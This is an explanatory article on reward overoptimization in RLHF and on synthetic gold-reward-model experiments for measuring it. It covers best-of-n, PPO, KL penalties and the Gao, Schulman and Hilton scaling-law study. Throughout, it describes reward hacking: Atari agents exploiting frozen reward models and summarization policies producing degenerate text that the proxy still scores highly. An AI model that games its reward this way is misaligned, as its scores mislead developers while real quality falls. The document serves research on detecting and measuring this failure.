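# Synthetic gold-reward-model experiments on reward overoptimization

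## Reward models, overoptimization and the problem of measuring it

Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would prefer a given response. Up to a point, higher scores go with better responses. Past that point, the scores keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, a failure called reward overoptimization. Researchers can study this failure without paying people to judge every response by running a synthetic gold-reward-model experiment. A large reward model, called the gold model, replaces the human judges, and its scores count as the truth within the experiment.

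### The human-feedback pipeline

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. RLHF covers qualities that no program can easily check, such as tone, helpfulness, and whether a summary leaves out something important. People can still judge these by comparing two attempts and picking the better one.

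Training starts from a language model that has only learned to continue text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, it may answer and then continue with whatever text tends to follow on the web. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on good answers that people have written to a set of prompts, until it answers in the same manner. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method became standard. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is called the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model choosing what to write.

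Next, the contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine responses make 36), and each pair yields one preference label, which records the response the contractor preferred but not how strong the preference was. The labels are also noisy, since two contractors looking at the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time.

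A reward model turns these labels into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Nobody supplies the right number for any response, so the numbers have to come out of the comparisons. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

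$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing the following loss, averaged over all labelled pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

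$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if the chosen response is 2 points below. In the second case, the next update raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a raw reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

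Reward models trained in this way predicted the preferences of the contractors who had supplied their labels about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another at roughly the same rate. However, the test uses ordinary responses, and optimization moves beyond them.

### Best-of-n and PPO

Once developers have a reward model, they can use it to improve responses without asking people anything further. The simplest way is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt from the initial policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. All the optimization comes from the selection, and it increases with n. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used values of n as high as 2,048 in their work training models to summarize Reddit posts.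 The method is wasteful because it discards every response but one, but it is so simple that little in the procedure can go wrong.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model instead. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, has meanwhile estimated what score to expect, and the difference between the outcome and the estimate is the advantage, $A$. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. To keep any single update small, PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's new probability and its old one, and maximizes

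$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Once a well-rewarded token has become 20% more likely than it was at the start of the batch, the expression becomes constant and does not further increase the token's probability until the next batch. The clip limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move over many batches.

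Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. RLHF uses human judgments efficiently because a finite set of them can support an unlimited amount of optimization, but this also creates problems. In production the sequence seldom runs just once, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Between updates, however, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes.

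### KL divergence and the KL penalty

Developers therefore want a number for how far the policy has moved, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the initial policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the optimized policy. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

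The divergence is the average, over responses written by the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the initial policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If only two responses were possible, and the initial policy wrote each half the time while the optimized policy wrote one of them 90% of the time, the divergence would be 0.37 nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. It is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one, because swapping the two policies changes the value. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so in practice programs sample responses from the optimized policy and average the log ratio.

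In RLHF the divergence usually appears as a penalty inside the reward. Stiennon and colleagues had PPO maximize

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the policy now writes a response 20 times as often as the initial policy did, the KL penalty subtracts about $3\beta$ from that response's reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model gives at least that much extra reward. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. The policy's distance from its starting point depends heavily on $\beta$. With one of their reward models, it was 3.8 nats when $\beta$ was 0.10 and 19 nats when $\beta$ was 0.05. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty as of 2026. Researchers also use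 the KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization, which raises other difficulties.

### Goodhart's law and the shape of the curve

The penalty is useful because the reward model cannot be right about everything. Nobody directly observes the true quality that developers want in a response, so they use the reward as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that quality. The reward model is limited in size and fitted to a limited number of noisy comparisons, most of them between responses of a fairly narrow kind.

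A reward model's flaws can look harmless at first. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether their reward models preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model preferred it less than two-thirds of the time, compared with about three-quarters for human judges. They also found that when a post's title was used as its summary, pasting the title in twice raised the score in about 42% of cases. No one writing a summary in good faith would do this, so the error doesn't matter on ordinary summaries, but an optimizer searching for high scores could exploit it.

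In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Goodhart's law is now popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the law to learned rewards and uses "overoptimization" to mean optimizing so much against the learned reward model that it hurts the true objective.

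*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation for why quality rises before it falls. Early in training, the policy still writes responses like those in the labelled data, where high reward and real quality mostly go together. Strong optimization pushes it towards kinds of response that were rare in those data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. For example, if the longer answer was the better one throughout the labelled pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and it will keep doing so when answers become far too long.

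Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with optimization ranging from light to very heavy, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with ones the posters had written themselves. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization people liked them less and less, even as the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One poster, a 28-year-old in San Jose, wanted to learn gymnastics. An overoptimized policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used much the same wording, including "stubbornly" and a plea for help at the end. Despite the strange wording, the summaries kept the gist of each post.

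Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may earn high rewards even on new prompts, so checking the reward on such prompts would not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues instead treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a finite sample is the proxy. Lambert also holds that overoptimization is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. If so, the useful questions are how far a policy can be optimized against a given reward model before quality declines, and how much a larger reward model or more labels would help.

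### The cost of the true-quality curve

Answering such questions requires plotting both the reward and true quality against the amount of optimization. The reward curve takes almost no extra work, since the reward model scores the responses anyway. The true-quality curve requires people to make new comparisons for every point, because at each stage of optimization the policy writes responses that nobody has judged before. Existing labels cover other responses, and the reward model cannot replace human judgment here because its own reliability is in question.

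Estimating how often people prefer one policy's responses to another's, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 2,500 comparisons when the two policies are close. Measuring ten points along the curve for each of ten reward models would take about 250,000. The entire dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released has 64,832 comparisons, and their training set alone took thousands of hours of labelling. Gao and colleagues say this expense is why researchers had often observed overoptimization but had not carefully measured it. They point out that the differences between policies are small and that fitting a mathematical law to the curve takes many measurements.

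### The gold model, the proxy and the policy

Gold-model experiments replace human judges with a gold reward model. The gold model supplies the preference labels, a usually smaller proxy model is trained on them, and the policy is optimized against the proxy using best-of-n or PPO. The average rewards that the proxy and gold models give the resulting responses are called the proxy score and the gold score. In these experiments, overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

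Take a single prompt, with invented numbers: "Explain to a child why the sky is blue." The initial policy writes two responses. The gold model gives one of them 1.4 and the other 0.6, so the label records a preference for the one with 1.4. The proxy model trains on this label and on many thousands like it, and never receives the gold model's scores. Now suppose the experimenter runs best-of-n with n = 4. The initial policy writes four new responses to the prompt, and both models score them, on a common scale:

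| New response | Proxy model's reward | Gold model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Best-of-n keeps C, which scores 0.9 above the average of the four responses under the proxy model but only 0.2 above it under the gold model, where B scores higher. The experimenter averages these gains over many prompts, then repeats the process at n = 10, 100 and 1,000 to produce the proxy and gold curves. With PPO, the experimenter pauses training at intervals and scores a fresh batch of responses with both models.

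Each gold judgment takes a moment of computing time, so collecting 250,000 of them is an ordinary workload. But the experiment cannot measure the gap between labels and what people really want, because it treats the gold model as right by definition. A human labeller may pick a response that only looks right, and a policy can exploit that too. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this second source of overoptimization the main limitation of their work.

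## Measuring true quality before the gold model, 2017 to 2022

Before the 2022 gold-model experiment, researchers who wanted a measure of quality separate from the proxy score used game scores, paid judges or a second reward model.

### Known rewards in games and simulators

The earliest of these approaches works only where a program can already compute the true reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. The software in both settings computes a true reward, such as the game score, which the researchers hid from the agent. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, and a reward model learned from those choices. In other runs, a short program replaced the person and always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

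The researchers had access to the true reward, so they could compare human labels with perfect synthetic ones. On most of the robot tasks, a human label was worth between half a synthetic label and a whole one. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, some agents behaved bizarrely because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

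Ibarz, Leike and colleagues studied this failure more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained reward models for nine Atari games on up to 6,800 labels, most of them synthetic. They froze the reward model from their best run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the actual game score fell sharply, though the published curves show only one run for each of these games. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued during training, the exploits were labelled as bad and the reward model stopped rewarding them.

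This experiment already had the structure of a gold-model experiment, because the labels came from a known reward, the agent optimized a reward learned from those labels, and the result was scored with the known reward. Synthetic labels also made failures easier to diagnose. With them, a low game score can only come from a reward model that fits the true reward badly or an agent that fails to maximize the learned reward. With human labels, the cause can also be labeling mistakes or real differences of opinion. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the human annotator penalized deaths, which do not affect the game score.

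The approach could not be carried over to summaries or chat responses, since no program computes their true quality.

### People judging policies at several stages of optimization

For language, researchers first obtained the true-quality curve from human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues produced their rising and falling curve by optimizing policies against an earlier version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. They varied the amount of optimization through the KL penalty, and the most heavily optimized policy reached a KL divergence of about 250. Each point on the curve shows how often people preferred a policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own, and the researchers plotted it beside the rate that the reward model predicted.

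"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also used best-of-n to plot human preference against the amount of optimization for three reward models and for ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. Human-rated curves could therefore reveal overoptimization and also show which of several targets withstood optimization better.

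These measurements could detect a collapse in quality, but they were too coarse to establish the shape of the curve or how it changes with the size of the reward model. For a sense of scale, the training data for the team's final reward model include 208 comparisons between the posters' summaries and those of a policy at 19 nats. A preference rate estimated from 208 comparisons has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points.

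The judgments also took a lot of supervision. Labellers went through paid training, and 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could check agreement. To see whether the labellers' standards drifted over the months, the researchers repeated a comparison between the same two sources of summaries in most batches, and the result stayed roughly constant.

Judging may also get harder as policies improve. Two labellers agreed 71% of the time when both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 60% when both came from the optimized policy of the same size, although the second figure has a standard error of six points. If the drop is real, human measurements are noisiest for the policies that matter most in a study of overoptimization.

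### Two reward models from one set of human labels

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic looked for overoptimization without collecting new labels. They had about 140,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers chose between two chatbot responses, judging either helpfulness or harmfulness. They split these comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then optimized policies against a model from the first half and used models from the second half only to measure the results. The two sets of reward models play the roles that training and test data usually play.

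In each of two experiments, Bai and colleagues trained seven policies, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each one with seven evaluators spanning the same range. In the first experiment, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the second, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, they subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand held-out samples from its scores.

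The two halves' models agreed closely early in training. In the run the team presented most prominently, they agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model being optimized gave higher scores than the evaluator. Their scores eventually diverged this way in every run. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter evaluator. These policies could write at most 32 tokens per response, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal exploits that depend on length.

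Each additional evaluation required only computing time, so the team could test 49 pairings of policy and evaluator per experiment. However, splitting the data weakens both models, because each learns from half the labels that developers would normally use. The evaluator's scores are also no more authoritative than those of the reward model it checks. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because the two models might fail in correlated ways. A gap between their scores is good evidence of overoptimization, but the lack of a gap is only weak evidence of safety, since a policy can exploit a mistake that both models have learned without causing their scores to diverge.

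Bai and colleagues regarded human comparison of successive versions of a policy as the rigorous test, and ran it on their final models. Crowdworkers chatted with two versions at once and chose the better response at each turn. The policies improved by much less than the reward model had predicted, but overoptimization explained only part of the shortfall. During training, the policy had written only the last response in a conversation produced by other models, whereas in the test the competing versions wrote the assistant's side of the whole conversation. When the team applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Human comparisons therefore isolate overoptimization only if people judge the same kind of material that the reward model scored. A gold model makes this easy, because the experimenter can have it score exactly the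 same responses as the reward model being tested.

### A known objective for best-of-n

In April 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* set out the mathematics for a case where the experimenter has access to the true objective. The post explains how to measure a whole best-of-n curve from one pool of $N$ responses. The estimate for each $n$ can use every subset of $n$ responses in the pool, which uses the responses more efficiently than running best-of-n many times and averaging the winners' true scores.

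To do this, sort the pool by proxy score, from rank 1 (worst) to rank $N$ (best). The response at rank $i$ wins a subset of size $n$ only if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. Its chance of being the winner of a random subset is therefore

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}$$

and the estimate of the true score under best-of-n is $\sum_i w_i R_{\text{true}}(y_i)$.

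For example, the four invented responses about the blue sky, in ascending order of proxy score, are A, B, D and C, with gold scores of 0.4, 1.5, 0.3 and 1.0. They form six pairs. A has the higher proxy score in none of them, B in one, D in two and C in three, so the estimate for n = 2 is (1.5 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 1.0) / 6 = 0.85. The estimates for n = 1, 3 and 4 are 0.80, 0.83 and 1.00. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) derived the estimator in *WebGPT*, for their work on a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web.

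The estimator reduces the number of samples needed, but it requires a true score for most of the pool, including responses that best-of-n would rarely select. This is practical with a model that can score thousands of responses cheaply, but not with paid judges.

The post also reports that in the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to get that far.

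### What a human-rated curve would cost

How much would it have cost to map overoptimization properly with people? For a preference rate $p$ estimated from $N$ independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error $m$ is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

When $p$ is near one half, a margin of two percentage points requires about 2,400 comparisons. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number to about 9,600.

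Such precision is useful because the differences are small. The best system that Nakano and colleagues built beat its human demonstrators in 56% of comparisons, six percentage points above an even split, and neighbouring points on an overoptimization curve can differ by much less. The difference between two points is also more uncertain than either point alone. With 2,400 comparisons at each, the margin of error on the difference is 2.8 percentage points.

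Measuring ten points on each of ten curves, one curve per proxy size, takes 240,000 comparisons for a margin of error of two percentage points, close to the rough figure of 250,000 above, and 960,000 for a margin of one. Christiano and colleagues reported that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.72 cents each. At that rate, 240,000 comparisons would cost about $1,700. Comparing summaries would cost more, because a judge has to read a post and two summaries, whereas those labellers watched clips of a second or two and usually answered within five seconds.

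Stiennon and colleagues' work allows a more realistic estimate. Their labellers spent thousands of hours on roughly 65,000 comparisons. If that means 2,000 hours, the lowest reasonable reading, each comparison took nearly two minutes and cost about 22 cents at the same minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The true cost was probably higher, since this estimate leaves out the researchers' time and assumes the lowest legal wage.

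The cost of gold scoring depends on the model and the hardware. A gold model with 6 billion parameters, the size Gao and colleagues used, needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so scoring a prompt and response that total 500 tokens takes about 6 trillion operations. A graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would produce about 17 scores a second. Scoring both responses in each of 240,000 comparisons would take eight hours and would cost $16 if the processor rents for $2 an hour.

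| | Margin of two points | Margin of one point |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per point | 2,400 | 9,600 |
| Comparisons for ten points on ten curves | 240,000 | 960,000 |
| Human labels at 0.72 cents (game clips) | $1,700 | $6,900 |
| Human labels at 22 cents (summaries) | $54,000 | $215,000 |
| Gold scores for the same responses | $16 | $64 |

These figures assume that people and the gold model score the same responses, but in practice they would not. People need to judge only the responses that the proxy selects, while the gold model usually scores every candidate so that the experimenter can use the estimator above. For 2,400 prompts with 1,000 candidates each, that means 2.4 million scores, which take 40 hours and cost $80. All the candidates come from the initial policy, so one set of gold scores serves every proxy and every value of n up to 1,000. PPO does not allow this reuse. A fairer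 comparison for best-of-n is $54,000 for human judgments against $80 for gold scores, or about 700 to one. Paying people to judge all 2.4 million responses would cost over $500,000, but using that figure would exaggerate the saving because nobody would design the human experiment that way.

Both versions also require generating the candidates and scoring them with the proxies, which may well take more compute than the gold scoring. The gold model still depends on human labour, because someone had to train it. Gao and colleagues took theirs from the InstructGPT project, where contractors had already supplied the labels. Using a gold model saves labour because those labels can be reused indefinitely.

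Fitting a smooth curve through ten points would also reduce the cost of human labels, because the curve pools information from all the points and each one can be less precise. With 500 comparisons per point, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points, and ten curves need 50,000 comparisons, or about $11,000 at 22 cents each. A large laboratory could afford one such experiment, but the cost would limit how many it could run. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the size of the policy and the KL penalty, and each new setting needs its own curves. They generated another 100,000 comparisons to train and test the proxies, which would have cost $22,000 at the same rate if humans had labelled them.

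### Consistency, speed and repeatable runs

Besides being cheaper than human labelling, a gold model gives the same response the same score each time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Human labels vary more. In the summarization project, two labellers agreed on 72% of the training comparisons. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the price, so Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison.

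Gold scores are also available on demand. An experimenter can score a policy every few minutes during training and, when the scores start to fall, go back and score more of the checkpoints around the peak. With human raters, each extra round of scoring means preparing another batch and waiting for the results.

Repeating a human study exactly is close to impossible because the judges change. Bai and colleagues did not keep their pool of crowdworkers fixed and thought its quality had probably improved during the project, which made earlier and later models harder to compare. A saved gold model does not change. If its developers release it, another team can rerun the experiment years later with one setting changed and attribute any difference in the gold score to that setting or to random variation between training runs. However, the gold model's mistakes also stay the same, and scoring more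 responses does not average them out.

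## The 2022 OpenAI experiment, step by step

Gao and colleagues published their gold-model experiment on 19 October 2022 and presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. The basic design is simple, but several details, such as how to scale the scores, affect what the curves mean.

### Models, prompts and labels

The researchers worked in the InstructGPT setting, where the prompts are instructions of many kinds. All the models come from the GPT-3 family. The researchers made the initial policies by fine-tuning GPT-3 models for two passes over the demonstrations that contractors had written for InstructGPT. Most of the experiments use a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers also used a policy with 6 billion parameters to test whether policy size matters.

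The gold model is InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ouyang and colleagues chose that size because reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable in training and greatly increased the compute needed for PPO, and they used this one model to train policies of every size. The proxies are smaller, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxies below 3 million parameters but excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance and their results were off the trend. The smooth trends below therefore describe only proxies that had learned something about the gold model's preferences.

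The policy generated pairs of responses for the training data, and the team always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, trained the proxies on 90,000, and held out the other 10,000 to measure how well each proxy predicted unseen labels.

The researchers then optimized the policy against each proxy. For best-of-n, they went up to n = 1,000 at first, using the estimator that recovers a whole curve from one pool of responses. They ran PPO with mostly default settings and no KL penalty, except in one set of runs that varied the penalty. They warn that other settings might produce different trends. At each stage they recorded the proxy and gold scores and plotted them against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy.

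### Putting the scores on one scale

To make the scores of different reward models comparable, Gao and colleagues made three adjustments, all after the optimization runs had finished.

The researchers first recentred every reward model by subtracting the average reward it gave the initial policy's responses. Both curves therefore start at 0, and a positive score is a gain over the starting point. The researchers also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average. They later decided that the rescaling was unnecessary but left it in.

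The remaining adjustment, recalibration, corrects a side effect of the labels. The two responses about the blue sky, for example, have gold rewards of 1.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference of 0.8 means a 69% chance of preferring the first response, but the label records only that the first response won. Because the labels don't show how narrow a win was, a proxy trained on them can keep lowering its loss by widening the difference between winners and losers. It might end up giving the two responses rewards of 5 and 1, which corresponds to a 98% chance of preferring the first.

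To undo this, the team used a validation set with soft labels, which record the gold model's probability $p$ of preferring the first response. They then multiplied all of a proxy's scores by a constant $c$, chosen to minimize the average of

$$-\big[\,p\log\sigma(c\,\Delta) + (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(c\,\Delta)\big)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the proxy's score for the first response minus its score for the second. For the blue-sky pair alone, the best constant is 0.2, which reduces the difference of 4 to 0.8. Now add a second invented pair, on which the proxy is equally confident but wrong: it puts the first response ahead by 4, while the gold model puts the other one ahead by 0.5. The best constant for the two pairs together is 0.034. The difference of 4 shrinks to 0.14, or 53% confidence. Recalibration thus compresses the scores of an unreliable proxy far more than those of a reliable one.

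After recalibration, the proxy score can serve as a forecast of the gold score. If a policy has a proxy score of 1.5 and a gold score of 0.6, the proxy–gold gap of 0.9 is the amount by which the proxy overestimated the gold score. Because recalibration uses a single constant fitted to ordinary responses, it can remove only general overconfidence. The errors that appear under optimization, which the experiment is meant to measure, remain in the scores.

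Rescaling the scores afterwards does not change any best-of-n result, because multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant preserves the ranking of responses. It probably has a negligible effect on PPO too, because Adam, the algorithm that updates the policy's parameters, scales its steps to the typical size of the gradients, which mostly cancels the overall scale of the reward. The scale would matter with a KL penalty, because the penalty is subtracted from the reward.

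### The two fitted curves

For both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold curves well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and also depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it stops rising. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the peak, and setting the formula itself to zero gives the point where the gold score has fallen back to its starting value.

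| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Value of $d$ at which the gold score is back to 0 | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(The paper's caption for its plot of the highest best-of-n gold scores gives $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the position of the peak and not its height.)

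With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and returns to 0 at $d = 5$. For reinforcement learning, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when $d = 4.5$ and returns to 0 at $d = 12.2$. The best-of-n curve always returns to 0 at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

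The researchers chose both formulas by trying different forms on all the curves they had, rather than deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right near the start. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixed the slope but made extrapolation substantially worse. They also tried $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, which needs a third coefficient. Its best fits had small values of $\gamma$, where it is close to the logarithmic form.

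The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, both changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy, so only $\beta$ depended on size, and it fell as the proxy grew. In the invented example above, cutting $\beta$ by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.36, raises the peak gold score by 19%. Because the trends were so regular, the team could predict the best attainable gold score for a proxy of a given size.

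The researchers also interpret the coefficients, attributing $\beta$ mostly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data, and the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves to selection for random noise in the proxy's scores. When they posted the work on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that the effects of Goodhart's law could be separated so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that at least some of the noise effect could be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry." The curves fit equally well under either view, so the fit doesn't show which is right.

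The proxy scores were harder to describe with a formula than the gold scores. The best-of-n proxy curve looks nearly straight when plotted against $d$, but it bends enough that a straight line fits it badly. Formulas of the same form as the gold ones underestimated the proxy scores at larger distances. This limits the practical use of the result, because developers of a real system have only proxy scores. They can't estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without gold scores, and they can't find the gold score's peak from the proxy curve.

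### The forecast at n = 60,000

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and only afterwards collected data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. They fairly call this "a true advance prediction," and it is a better test than fitting curves they had already seen, which any flexible formula can do.

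Using 60 times as many samples raises $d$, the variable in the formula, only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the forecast extends the curve by about 30%. That is respectable for a formula with two coefficients, but it is little evidence that the formula holds at distances several times larger. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and checked it against the later part. This is weaker evidence because they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

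At the earlier estimate of 17 gold scores a second, scoring 60,000 responses to one prompt takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

### How much data, and how large a policy

To isolate the effect of data quantity, Gao and colleagues kept the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters and trained it on different numbers of preference comparisons. For best-of-n, they also ran every combination of proxy size and data size. More data generally led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

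Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them produced correspondingly poor gold scores. The team tested whether more training steps would help by passing over the same data several times. This barely lowered the loss, while adding new comparisons lowered it much more. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, brought it to 0.655.

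The figure of 2,000 may not apply in other settings. Labels from this gold model contain no random noise, whereas human labels contain a lot, so a project with human labellers might need more labels before its reward model learns anything useful. Oddly, the larger proxies did not pass the threshold substantially sooner. The 2022 version of the paper notes that this contradicts other internal findings at OpenAI and may be an artifact of the setup.

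Above the threshold, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones usually improved faster. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow the amount of data as cleanly as they followed proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later addressed this gap in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, they found that the peak gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

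The team also found only weak support for the idea that a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons is enough to predict how well it withstands optimization, whatever combination of model size and training data produced that loss. If loss were enough, developers could judge a reward model without optimizing anything against it.

To test the effect of policy size, the team compared the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the proxy–gold gap was almost the same size throughout, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. It also moved less far from its starting point with each training step. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar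 results.

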